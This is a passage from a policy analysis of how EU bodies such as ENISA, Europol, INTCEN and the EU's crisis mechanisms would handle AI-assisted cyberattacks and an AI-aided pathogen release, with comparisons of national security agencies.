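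ENISA depends heavily on what governments ask of it and tell it. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down hospitals in Portugal. If Portugal asks, ENISA can help assess the incident, advise the technicians handling it and later look into the technical causes. Otherwise it works from public information and whatever states volunteer. It cannot inspect the hospitals, order them to install an update or send in a team uninvited. Under the NIS2 Directive, national authorities have the powers to inspect and give orders.

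ENISA also provides the secretariat for the network of national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), runs exercises and prepares certification schemes for digital products.

ENISA also has a newer source of information that depends less on governments. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty was scheduled to start on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers submit the reports through a platform that ENISA runs, and the reports go to both ENISA and a national response team. The national team may delay passing a report on to other countries for security reasons. ENISA can therefore see flaws that attackers are exploiting across the market, including in countries whose governments rarely share much information.

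AI could overwhelm that system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy organisation, points out that the reporting rules were written before AI became much faster at finding flaws. It expects companies to struggle with the deadlines and ENISA to struggle with the volume of reports. Companies must report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it, so a model that finds 10,000 unknown flaws does not automatically trigger 10,000 compulsory reports. But if AI also makes it quicker to turn a flaw into an attack, the number of compulsory reports will rise.

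### ENISA's assessment of the threat

ENISA has to report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union every two years. In its 2026 report, the member states averaged 71.53 out of 100 on an index of cybersecurity capabilities and resources, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). The national response teams, which would be the first to handle an AI-assisted attack, scored 54.76, and their maturity varied between countries.

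The scores warrant some caution because they are based partly on what governments reported about themselves. Nearly all member states declared advanced policies on supply-chain security, which produced a score of 89.91, but the organisations that have to manage those risks generally said they were not ready.

ENISA found that newer AI models make it faster to find and exploit flaws. According to TechCentral.ie, ENISA has seen criminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages, create fake audio and video, and partly automate the development of malicious software. Most of these uses improve on old methods. Ideologically motivated attacks were the most numerous but usually did little damage, whereas attacks for money caused the worst short-term disruption to businesses. Groups linked to foreign states continued to spy on public administrations.

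Researchers who find security flaws, including those who use AI to do so, need a safe and legal way to report them. The number of member states with a national policy for this rose from 7 in 2024 to 17, leaving 10 without one. ENISA also reported that the Union lacks a shared, complete and timely picture of a crisis. This is unsurprising, since the agency responsible for much of that picture relies on voluntary information.

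### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act and amendments to NIS2. ENISA would issue early alerts about cyber threats and, with Europol and the national response teams, help companies recover from ransomware. It would also do more to coordinate national authorities' supervision of companies that operate in several countries. ENISA's role would grow, but the Commission would remain the only supervisor of general-purpose AI models.

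Most of the political argument has been about foreign suppliers. The Commission wanted the Union to be able to designate a whole country as a source of serious cyber risk. Companies linked to that country could then become high-risk suppliers and lose access to critical networks. The draft gave operators 36 months to remove such suppliers' equipment from mobile networks. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that governments wanted a more flexible deadline.

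*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the governments had dropped the power to designate countries by early December 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing Politico, attributed the change to fear of Chinese trade restrictions. The Union could still exclude individual suppliers. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who is working on the law, objected that the Union could lose geopolitical influence if it will not even name higher-risk states.

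The reported reason for this was trade, so it is weak evidence that governments were defending their sole responsibility for national security, even though deciding that a foreign country is a threat is close to the core of that responsibility. The draft still has to complete the legislative procedure, and Parliament may try to restore the power.

A separate proposal shows more clearly that governments want to keep control of information. The Commission had proposed a single EU entry point, run by ENISA, where organisations would report cyber incidents. In its position of October 2026, the Council replaced this with an entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If the Council's version survives negotiations with Parliament, a hospital would report an attack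 to its own country first, and ENISA would depend on what that country passed on.

### The July 2026 Action Plan

The Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* assigns much of the practical work on AI to ENISA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy traces the pressure for a plan to April 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with advanced hacking capabilities that European governments struggled to access. Temporary American export controls added to the urgency. The Center notes that the plan creates no new legal obligations and proposes no legislation. The Commission therefore has to carry it out with existing powers, public money and the cooperation of companies.

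| Commitment | Who leads | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and secure use of AI | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Faster handling of software flaws | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Commission with ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
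| Pilot campaign to secure open-source software | ENISA | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Competition for AI that repairs software flaws | Commission | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| EU evaluation capacity | Commission | 2027 |
| Working group on frontier AI in defence | Commission | No date |

The evaluation capacity is the commitment most closely related to the Commission's supervision of providers. The Commission will invite bids to set it up. The evaluators would examine what a model can do and whether the provider's safeguards work, ideally before release. They must cover cybersecurity, and the Commission also hopes for early warnings about biotechnology. Providers could use the results to meet the Code of Practice, and the AI Office would have a European alternative to the mostly foreign evaluators available today.

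These evaluators would not decide whether a model complies with the AI Act. The Commission says in a footnote that the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". An evaluator could report that a model's safeguards failed, but only the Commission could act on the finding. Conflicts of interest could become more common if evaluators work for both providers and the AI Office, because Europe has so few qualified teams.

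### Testing for defence and evaluation for compliance

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, are to build the testing platform, where organisations can try out AI for defending their own networks. The Commission's short summary of the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names energy, transport, health, finance and public administration as sectors that could use it.

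Participants would arrange their own access to a model, pay their own costs and be responsible for their test methods. ENISA would select the participants and combine their results. Much of the testing would take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a mistake cannot damage real equipment. The Commission wants to expand existing ranges and build new ones only in sectors that have none.

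To see why the Commission separates this from evaluation under the AI Act, suppose testers hide ten weaknesses in the network of a simulated power company. A real power company would test a model there to find out how many weaknesses it detects, how many false alarms it raises and whether its repairs keep the electricity on. The AI Office would want to know whether a malicious user could get the model to exploit the weaknesses, and whether the provider's safeguards would stop that user.

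If the model finds all ten weaknesses, it is useful to the power company, and the AI Office has a reason to examine the safeguards closely. A model that refuses to work on the network at all may look very safe to the AI Office but is useless to the power company. The Commission says the two kinds of test also need different skills and resources.

Doing well on ENISA's platform therefore does not prove that a model complies with the AI Act, and compliance does not guarantee that a model will work well in a hospital. The platform's results could still be relevant to both questions. If a participant discovered that a model could take over a simulated power grid by itself, the AI Office would need to know. The Commission's plan sets out no procedure for passing on such a finding, although the Commission's own research service will help run the platform. Confidentiality rules could make sharing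 such findings harder, because participants may agree to share their results only in combined form.

### Access to restricted models

The blueprint for structured access deals with the more basic problem that European defenders may be unable to get the best models at all. The Commission accepts that providers can have good safety reasons for restricting a model, but complains that they often do not explain how they choose who gets access.

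The blueprint is supposed to set out criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as a national authority, a power company or a university research group. It should also include security conditions, so that a stolen password at one approved organisation does not give criminals access to the model. Providers would have a way to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and organisations with access could share what they learned. The Commission will consider buying access jointly with member states.

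All of this depends on providers agreeing to use the blueprint. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations and pointed to the EU's reliance on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. An American company could agree with every criterion in the blueprint and still serve American customers first.

The blueprint is in some tension with the Commission's other role as supervisor. The Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a risk-reducing measure, so a provider that keeps a powerful model from most Europeans may be doing what the Code recommends. The blueprint encourages the same provider to give more European defenders access. The two aims are compatible if those defenders are well chosen, but every additional organisation with access is another possible source of a leak.

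The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that if Europe, the United States and other partners each develop their own access and evaluation procedures, providers may have to go through several inconsistent ones, and defenders will get the tools later. The G7 discussed a common framework for "trusted partners" at its 2026 summit, but no concrete progress had followed when the Center wrote.

### The working group with the European Defence Agency

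The Commission also plans a working group on the security risks of using frontier AI in defence and in critical systems with both military and civilian uses. The group would include ENISA, the member states and the European Defence Agency, which answers to the Council and helps governments develop military capabilities together.

This part of the plan comes closest to the activities the AI Act excludes. An army's battle-planning system is outside the Act, but the army may build it on a commercial model. The model's maker could cut off access, or a foreign intelligence service could steal its weights. Defence ministries have good reason to discuss such problems with one another, and the working group lets the Commission join that discussion without giving it authority over the army's system. The plan sets no deadline for the group and does not include it among its nine key actions, which suggests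 that the group is at an early stage.

### Progress on the plan by December 2026

It is unclear how much the Commission and ENISA had delivered by early December 2026. The blueprint and the testing platform were due in the last quarter, which had not yet ended. Work on guidance and on handling software flaws was due to begin in the third quarter, but InfoCom's November account of ENISA's report still described the changes to flaw handling as proposals.

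Some of what the plan lists already existed. In April, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU institutions, had published advice on AI-assisted discovery of flaws. The Commission had already chosen a consortium called EUROPA to develop an open-source frontier model. The plan also describes the Commission's enforcement powers over providers, which come from the AI Act.

The hardest technical problem is probably repair. The European Commission acknowledges that AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to fix them, which favours attackers. A hospital cannot always install an update immediately, since the update might disable a scanner that patients need that day. The planned competition therefore concentrates on systems that can help with the whole repair process. Even a very good winning system would take time to reach hospitals.

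### Europol's support for national police

Europol's legal basis is Article 88 TFEU, which is unrelated to Article 88 of the AI Act. It gives Europol the job of helping national police forces fight terrorism, serious crime that affects two or more member states, and crime that harms a common interest covered by EU policy. Europol may collect and analyse information and help organise joint investigations. Any operational action needs the agreement of the state where it takes place, and only national authorities may use coercive measures such as arrests and searches.

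Suppose an AI company notices that a gang is using its model to write ransomware and that the victims are in nine member states. Since a 2022 reform, the company can send the relevant personal data directly to Europol, even if it does not know which police forces are responsible. Europol's analysts can compare the data with other cases, identify the nine countries and pass the information to each one. Police in the country where the gang lives must then obtain any necessary warrants and make the arrests.

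Europol has had a European Cybercrime Centre since 2013. In May 2024 it coordinated Operation Endgame, an action against networks of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware. France, Germany and the Netherlands led the operation. Police took down more than 100 servers and arrested four people, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia. Europol provided coordination and analysis, but it had no power to seize the servers itself.

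Europol has also published assessments of AI-enabled crime. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, it warned that language models could help with fraud, disinformation and cybercrime, and that people with little technical knowledge could use them to write malicious code. In its broader threat assessment of March 2025, Europol said that AI was making criminal operations faster and easier to scale, and suggested that fully autonomous AI could one day lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI.

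That assessment is better supported on everyday crime than in its prediction of criminal networks controlled by AI. Europol relies heavily on cases reported by national police, which include plenty of fraud using cloned voices and fake messages. These cases are a less reliable guide to the most sophisticated attacks, which may go undetected for months. The police cases available at the time also could not establish how likely AI-controlled networks were.

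Europol's present mandate covers cybercrime, including ransomware, whether or not the gang uses AI. But Henna Virkkunen told Reuters in 2025 that the mandate did not include hybrid threats and sabotage, according to The Star's *EU Commission to propose expanding the role of pan-European police agency Europol* (2025). Hybrid threats are hostile actions that mix methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation, usually below the level of open war. Agence Europe's *European Commission presents internal security strategy for the EU* reported that the Commission also saw a lack of resources as an obstacle.

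If a foreign state hires criminals to use AI to disable a power station, Europol can treat the hackers as cybercriminals, but it has a weaker basis for analysing the wider sabotage campaign. Member states may also withhold information from Europol if supplying it would harm their essential security interests or reveal specific intelligence activities in the field of national security. A government that thinks a foreign intelligence service is behind the attack may therefore tell Europol very little.

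### The 2026 proposal for Europol

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Europol Regulation to replace the one from 2016. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission had floated doubling the agency's staff. The draft explicitly denies Europol coercive powers and leaves arrests and searches to national police, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol*. Stanciuc's headline therefore overstates the change. "Operational" here means that Europol would join investigations earlier and provide more of the tools.

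A state could ask for a Europol Support Office, staffed by police officers who had worked at Europol and who would report both to the agency and to the local authorities. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* adds that investigators from different countries could work on the same case in a shared data space, and that Europol would develop digital tools for national forces.

The most important change for threats from AI is probably the plan for centres that concentrate expertise on hybrid threats, including ransomware and sabotage of critical infrastructure. These centres would help fill the gap in the current mandate, but governments would still have an incentive to keep cases involving foreign states within their own intelligence services.

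The Commission estimates the extra cost to the EU budget at €1.053 billion, which would bring Europol's total to almost €3 billion for 2028 to 2034, or a little over €400 million a year. Member states would spend about €590 million over the first seven years, mainly on connecting their systems, against expected savings of only €42 million from avoiding duplicate investments. The financial case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the new arrangements help police solve more serious crime.

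The objections are more about how Europol handles data than about arrests. At present, Europol may generally store data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects and victims, in connection with existing investigations. Romain Lanneau argues in Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) that the draft would let Europol search data on people with no link to an investigation in order to decide whether the data are relevant. He also cites former Europol officials who told journalists in May 2026 that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its normal data protection controls.

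Supporters can point out that a criminal who uses AI to attack small firms in many countries may leave only one minor clue in each. Analysts can find the pattern only by comparing the clues. This is a stronger argument for comparing data from cases that police are already investigating than for collecting data on people with no known connection to any crime. Agence Europe reports that the draft would require Europol to review every three years whether it still needs each item of personal data, and would bar it from keeping any for more than five years.

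*Upgrading Europol (2026)* describes a gradual transformation that began before this proposal, as Europol gained the ability to process large and complex datasets with the help of AI. Europol has no powers of arrest, but it can still gain influence if national police increasingly choose their suspects from its analysis, so the safeguards on that analysis matter.

The Commission also wants to strengthen Eurojust, the agency that helps national prosecutors work together. Eurojust would be able to look for links between cases on its own initiative and do more on cybercrime, according to EEAS's *Commission proposes new measures to better tackle cross-border crime and terrorism*. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposals (European Judicial Network, *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed*, 2026). Europol's new mandate is meant to start on 1 January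 2028, so Europol will respond to any attack before then under its existing rules.

### Intelligence that member states choose to share

Police files and technical reports rarely show what a foreign intelligence service intends to do with an AI model. The EU Intelligence and Analysis Centre (INTCEN) is the EU body that tries to answer such questions. It is part of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which the Council set up by a decision in 2010. INTCEN has no founding law of its own comparable to the Cybersecurity Act.

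INTCEN has no spies and does not intercept communications. If EU leaders want to know whether a hostile state is using AI agents against European ministries, INTCEN can ask the national services what they know. Each service decides whether to answer and how much to reveal, so INTCEN may never learn of a campaign that only one service has noticed. Services that do answer usually send a finished assessment instead of the raw intelligence. INTCEN's analysts combine the replies with diplomatic reports, satellite images and public information, then brief EU leaders and national governments.

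Services have understandable reasons for withholding intelligence. A detailed account of how a hostile agency uses a model could reveal that someone has an informant there, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Many services therefore prefer to share the most sensitive material directly with a few trusted partners. Article 73 TFEU leaves room for this by allowing member states to organise cooperation among their national security services under their own responsibility.

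INTCEN therefore mainly helps assess threats. It can warn governments, but it cannot require a service to investigate a suspected campaign, and it has no role in stopping one.

### The proposed intelligence unit in the Commission

In an October 2024 report for the Commission on Europe's preparedness for crises, the former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö recommended that the EU develop a full service for intelligence cooperation. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had begun setting up its own intelligence unit under its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Commission confirmed that it was considering a small unit in its Secretariat-General, the department that serves the president, but said it had set no timetable. The unit would make better use of information from national services and would not send out its own spies.

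Senior officials in the diplomatic service opposed the new unit because INTCEN already does this work. Their objection is strong if the unit would ask the same national services for the same assessments. The unit could also make matters worse, because services that hesitate to share secrets with one EU body may be no more willing to share them with a second.

Article 4(2) TEU is a weaker objection to a unit of this kind. The Commission would not interfere with a state's responsibility for national security by analysing information the state had sent voluntarily. A power to demand intelligence, or to collect it secretly on a member state's territory, would be very different, and governments would strongly resist it.

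For frontier AI, the best argument for the unit inside the Commission is that the Commission now receives information that INTCEN does not automatically get. Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, while national services may know which foreign agency was behind them. Officials who could see both might recognise a campaign sooner. But the Commission could achieve much of this by giving a few AI Office staff security clearance and letting them work regularly with INTCEN. That would also avoid the risk that American or Chinese providers might report less openly to their regulator because they thought their reports would go straight to an intelligence office in the same institution.

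## EU crisis-response arrangements

ENISA, Europol and INTCEN can support governments during an attack, but none of them takes charge. The Union has a set of separate emergency arrangements, which it developed for cyberattacks, natural disasters, epidemics and war.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who decides | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 incident reports | The organisation under attack | National authorities | Early information and technical advice |
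| CSIRTs network | National response teams | The same teams | Shared technical analysis |
| EU-CyCLONe | National cyber crisis authorities | The same authorities | An overall assessment and proposals for ministers |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | A national authority | ENISA with the Commission | Private incident responders |
| Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) | The Council presidency | Governments in the Council | Political coordination |
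| Union Civil Protection Mechanism | The country that needs help | Each country that offers help, and the Commission for the EU's own reserve | Teams, equipment and medical supplies |
| Solidarity clause (Article 222 TFEU) | The affected state | The Council, then each state for its own contribution | EU instruments and national military resources |
| Mutual assistance (Article 42(7) TEU) | The state under attack | Each other state | Any help a state chooses to give, including military aid |
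| Cyber sanctions | A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief | The Council, unanimously | Travel bans and asset freezes |

### The Cyber Blueprint's three levels

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint, describes who should do what in a major cyberattack. This non-binding text gives member states primary responsibility for responding and divides the work into three levels.

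At the technical level, the national CSIRTs exchange information through their network and try to work out how the attackers got in. At the operational level, EU-CyCLONe estimates how far the damage could spread and proposes ways to limit it. Its members are the national cyber crisis authorities. Under the EU's *NIS 2 directive* (2022), the Commission joins them when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant effect on the sectors the directive covers, and otherwise only observes. At the political level, ministers in the Council decide on matters such as a diplomatic response.

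An incident counts as large-scale if it exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two states. It becomes a cyber crisis if it stops the internal market from working properly or poses serious risks to public security and safety in several states. Each network decides for itself whether to activate.

Parts of this system are unfinished. The Council gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale, and member states may rate the same attack differently before then. The Council also asked the Commission to propose a set of compatible secure communication tools by the end of 2026, which the institutions and networks are to agree on in 2027.

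### The Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created a reserve of private security companies that can help contain a cyberattack and begin recovery. A hospital under attack has to rely on its national response team or cyber crisis authority to request this help, and the request must explain what the country has already done to limit the damage.

ENISA runs the Reserve and is legally required to reply to requests within 48 hours. In the Cyber Blueprint, the Council recommends that the companies start work within 24 hours of the request, so a reply could meet the legal deadline but come too late for the Blueprint's target.

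If several countries request help from the Reserve at once, ENISA and the Commission rank the requests by criteria such as severity, the type of organisation affected and the risk of the attack spreading to other states. They may have to choose between requests because the Reserve is small. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) gives the Reserve's budget as €36 million over three years. By comparison, Ireland's health service expected the 2021 ransomware attack to cost it about €100 million.

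Countries can convert unused expert days into preventive work. The European Commission encourages them to use these days to address AI-powered threats, for example by scanning networks for weaknesses. Preventive work may be the Reserve's best use against AI-assisted attacks, because a few dozen specialists can check many hospitals' networks over a year but can rebuild only a few at once.

### Political coordination and civil protection

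The Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) brings national governments and EU institutions together in a major crisis of any kind. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate it, after consulting the affected states, the Commission and the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief). In the lighter mode, participants share information and receive joint reports from the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service. In full activation, the presidency also calls round tables where officials look for gaps in the response. IPCR has been fully activated for the refugee crisis in 2015, COVID-19 in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Activation does not give the EU the power to command national police forces or health services.

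The Union Civil Protection Mechanism coordinates practical help between countries. A country sends a request to the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which passes it to the other participating countries, and each decides what to offer. When Italy requested face masks this way in February 2020, no member state initially offered any. The Commission then added medical supplies to rescEU, a reserve that the Union finances and individual states host. The Commission decides where to send rescEU supplies, in coordination with the requesting and hosting countries, so the Mechanism no longer depends entirely on voluntary offers.

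### Solidarity, mutual assistance and sanctions

Article 222 TFEU requires the Union and its member states to act jointly if a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster hits one of them. The affected government must ask for help, and under the Council's 2014 rules the crisis must exceed what it can handle. Invoking the clause automatically activates the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The Union must then use all its instruments, but a declaration attached to the treaties lets each state choose how to meet its duty of solidarity. No state invoked the clause in its first fifteen years, probably because governments could get most of the same help through civil protection without declaring that they were overwhelmed.

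Article 42(7) TEU applies to "armed aggression" on a member state's territory. The other states must then help by all the means in their power, although this does not affect the neutrality of countries such as Austria and Ireland. France invoked the article after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015 and negotiated contributions with each government separately, with almost no role for the EU institutions. A cyberattack could qualify if its effects resembled those of an armed attack, but the treaty sets no threshold and each government would judge the claim for itself.

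Since 2019, the Union has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks from outside the Union that have a significant effect, as well as for attempts. The Council can ban the people responsible from entering the Union, freeze their assets and forbid anyone in the Union to give them money. It can do so without formally blaming a foreign government, which is useful when the evidence identifies particular hackers but not clearly the state behind them.

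### Case 1: an attack on hospitals in five states

Suppose a criminal group outside the EU uses a frontier model to find an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use to share scans. The group's AI agents then encrypt patient records in Austria, Belgium, Latvia, Portugal and Slovenia.

On the first day, hospitals cancel operations and turn ambulances away. Each of the five governments decides for itself whether to declare an emergency, move patients or call in the army. The European Union (2022) requires a hospital to send an early warning to its national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The warning must state, where applicable, whether the hospital suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It does not have to mention AI, and the hospital's technicians would have no obvious way to tell that a model found the flaw.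 Where possible, the response team gives initial feedback within another 24 hours, according to the copy of the directive in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*.

The Slovenian team may think an incident is local until it compares information with the Latvian team. When an incident affects several countries, NIS2 requires the authorities to inform the other affected states and ENISA where appropriate. But each government can withhold details if disclosure would harm its essential security interests, so the other teams may receive an incomplete account.

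Within 72 hours, the hospitals send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the damage and any indicators of compromise (traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers). If the same addresses appear in all five countries, the CSIRTs network can conclude that one group is probably responsible. The network advises EU-CyCLONe that the incident is large-scale, and EU-CyCLONe briefs the Council.

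Each of the five governments again decides for itself whether to ask for help from the Reserve and whether to order its other hospitals to disconnect the software. Disconnecting it protects patient records but prevents doctors from seeing scans from elsewhere. Austria might disconnect every hospital while Portugal leaves its hospitals connected.

Later that week the presidency could activate IPCR, and ministers could agree on a common public message, though each government would still choose what to tell its population. Latvia could also send intensive-care patients abroad through the Civil Protection Mechanism, which Ukraine has used to transfer thousands of patients since 2022. The other governments would decide how many beds to offer.

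The hospitals must submit a final report one month after the 72-hour notification. If the attack is still going on at that point, they submit a progress report instead, and the final report within a month of handling the incident. The final report must describe the probable root cause, so it may be the first of the hospitals' reports to mention an AI model. Other countries may learn little from it, because national authorities send ENISA only anonymised, combined data on such incidents every three months.

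ENISA can write a detailed review for the EU networks if the Commission or EU-CyCLONe requests one and the affected states approve. A government could refuse approval to avoid embarrassment over the state of its hospitals.

Finding out who carried out the attack may take even longer. Police in the five countries can compare evidence through Europol. Their intelligence services may have more information than the police but share less of it. If the evidence points to a foreign state, each government decides whether to accuse that state publicly.

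All 27 governments would have to agree to sanctions against the group. In a close precedent, the Council in June 2024 sanctioned two members of the group behind the Conti and TrickBot malware, which criminals had used against health services and banks. Sanctions probably have little practical effect on people who live in Russia and keep no money in the Union.

Article 42(7) would not apply to an attack by a gang that wanted money. If many patients had died and evidence emerged months later that a foreign government had directed the attack, one of the five states could invoke the article. The other governments might disagree about whether encrypting records can amount to armed aggression.

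### Case 2: the release of an engineered pathogen

Suppose a man uses an AI model's advice to make a respiratory virus more dangerous and releases it in a Brussels railway station. Nobody notices for a week or more. Then hospitals in Belgium, France and the Netherlands admit patients with an unusual pneumonia, and doctors treat it as a natural outbreak.

Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border health threats covers this situation whatever the cause, because it applies to threats of biological, chemical, environmental or unknown origin. A national health authority must send an alert through the EU's Early Warning and Response System within 24 hours of becoming aware of a threat that meets the regulation's criteria. The threat must be unusual, severe, fast-growing or beyond national capacity, it must affect or be able to affect more than one member state, and it must potentially require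 a coordinated EU response. A national authority decides whether a few cases meet these criteria, and a slow decision could delay the alert by days.

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency in Stockholm, then assesses the risk. It can compare samples from the three countries and send experts to a country that wants them. National governments discuss the assessment in the Health Security Committee, which can recommend measures but not impose them.

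If the outbreak spreads, the Commission can formally recognise a Union-wide public health emergency, a stronger decision than it can take in a cyberattack. The Council can then activate an emergency framework for medicines and equipment, which gives more tasks to the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA). Despite its name, HERA is a department of the Commission, which set it up in 2021 after difficulties buying COVID-19 supplies. It can monitor stocks, buy vaccines on behalf of member states and help manufacturers expand production.

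Governments keep most of the decisions that affect people directly:

| Decision | What the Union contributes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating patients or closing schools | ECDC advice and shared guidance | Each government |
| Checking travellers at borders between member states | Limits and procedures in EU border law | Each government |
| Buying vaccines jointly | HERA negotiates contracts | Each government chooses whether to take part |
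| Using an unapproved medicine in an emergency | Scientific advice from the EU medicines agency | Each government may authorise it temporarily |
| Choosing who gets the first doses | ECDC advice | Each government |
| Investigating and arresting the suspect | Europol compares evidence | National police and prosecutors |

The response changes once a laboratory finds signs that the virus was engineered. Belgium now has both an epidemic and a possible terrorist attack, and its police and intelligence services may want to keep the evidence secret while they look for accomplices. But doctors need some of it immediately. If the man asked the model how to make the virus resist a particular drug, hospitals could learn from his conversations not to rely on that drug. Belgium's government would have to decide how much evidence to release, and no health body in the EU could force it to release any.

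The solidarity clause fits this case better than it fits the hospital attack, since it expressly covers terrorist attacks. Belgium could invoke it if its hospitals were overwhelmed. But France and the Netherlands would be short of beds and nurses too, and in a fast epidemic the rest of the Union might soon be as well, leaving less help for Belgium. Stockpiles built before the outbreak would probably matter more than the clause.

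Cyber sanctions would not fit at all, because the man attacked no computer. The Council could consider its terrorism sanctions instead.

### Crises that begin with an AI model

No arrangement in either case is written specifically for a crisis caused by an AI model. This mostly does no harm, because the rules depend on an incident's effects. A locked hospital network is a significant incident whether a person or an AI agent locked it, and ECDC tracks an engineered virus much as it would a natural one. A separate procedure for AI crises could slow the response, since officials would first have to find out whether AI was involved.

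A model's provider may have information that the responders need. In the hospital case, the provider could close the group's accounts, search its records for other targets, and perhaps work out which flaw the group will exploit next. But somebody has to ask it to search, and the hospitals may not know which model the attackers used. The AI Office might know, but perhaps only once the provider's slower incident report arrives.

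The Council's Cyber Blueprint does not mention AI or the AI Office, although it lists about a dozen health bodies and systems, including HERA, that may have to work with the cyber networks. The European Commission's Action Plan, adopted a year later, encourages national cybersecurity authorities to work with the AI Board in assessing how well prepared critical infrastructure is, and suggests that ENISA help AI providers share information about threats. But the AI Board and the group of cybersecurity authorities it would work with are policy forums, poorly suited to responding to an emergency. The plan does not name EU-CyCLONe or the CSIRTs network.

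The Commission is the obvious link between the AI Office and the EU's cyber crisis networks, because it contains the AI Office, observes the CSIRTs network and sits in EU-CyCLONe during large-scale incidents. Its cybersecurity officials work in the same department as the AI Office. Its internal alert system, ARGUS, can bring together all the relevant departments, including HERA, in a major crisis. In the hospital case, the AI Office could tell EU-CyCLONe that a provider had seen its model used against hospital software, and EU-CyCLONe could pass back technical details for the provider to search for.

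The AI Act already allows such warnings, so this link needs a procedure more than a new law. The procedure would have to specify who in the AI Office is on duty, what they may pass on and how quickly. ENISA could do part of the job as secretariat to both networks, but it has no power to demand answers from an AI provider. The Council has asked EU-CyCLONe to produce diagrams by June 2026 showing how information should flow in a crisis, and it would be sensible to include the AI Office in them.

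In the Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025, the Commission and the High Representative proposed 30 key actions for crises of every kind, but none of them is a procedure for the failure or misuse of an AI model. The actions include a crisis hub in the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, which could still help in the pathogen case, where health officials, police and the AI Office would otherwise each hold only part of the evidence.

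EU exercises have rehearsed large parts of the first case. In 2022, ENISA's *Cyber Europe* exercise simulated an attack on hospitals that grew into an EU-wide crisis. ENISA concluded that health organisations should test their plans more often and give their security teams more money and staff. The 2024 exercise simulated attacks on energy companies by a foreign power. Neither scenario involved an attack that began with a commercial AI model, so the exercises offer little evidence about whether the AI Office and the cyber networks could work together.

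The Council asked ENISA to test the Blueprint at the next *Cyber Europe*, with the political level taking part. Organisers could easily test the missing link by having an actor play an AI provider who phones the AI Office on the second day to report suspicious accounts, then checking whether the message reaches the hospitals.

These arrangements are harder to apply to a danger that has not yet caused damage. Suppose criminals steal the weights of a model that can break into hospital networks but have not used it. No hospital has an incident to report, no country has a disaster and nobody is ill. The presidency can open an IPCR monitoring page for a crisis that may be developing, and national teams can warn hospitals, if someone tells them. The 27 governments would then have to decide how much disruption to accept, such as taking hospital software offline, to guard against an attack that might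 never come.

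## National security agencies and AI institutes

National governments make most of the decisions in a crisis of this kind, and Article 4(2) TEU leaves each of them free to choose which agencies advise it and which act. It does not require a state to have any particular agency, so a government can be solely responsible for its country's security without employing anyone who can test a frontier model. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland have made very different arrangements.

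| | France | Germany | Netherlands | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests frontier models | INESIA, through its member bodies | AISI Deutschland, since August 2026 | No dedicated institute by the end of 2025 | No dedicated institute by the end of 2025 |
| Warns the government | SGDSN, ANSSI, intelligence services | BSI, intelligence services | AIVD, military intelligence, cyber centre | Cyber centre, police, military intelligence |
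| Acts against attackers | Military cyber command, intelligence services, police | Mainly police | Intelligence services, military cyber command, police | Mainly police |
| One office for risks from advanced AI | No, though the SGDSN comes close | No, two ministries share the lead | No | No |
| Size | SGDSN: €318 million in 2026. ANSSI: a little over 600 staff | BSI: more than 1,500 staff. AISI: budget undecided in August 2026 | AIVD: more than 2,000 staff | Cyber centre: target of at least 70 staff by 2026 |

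### France

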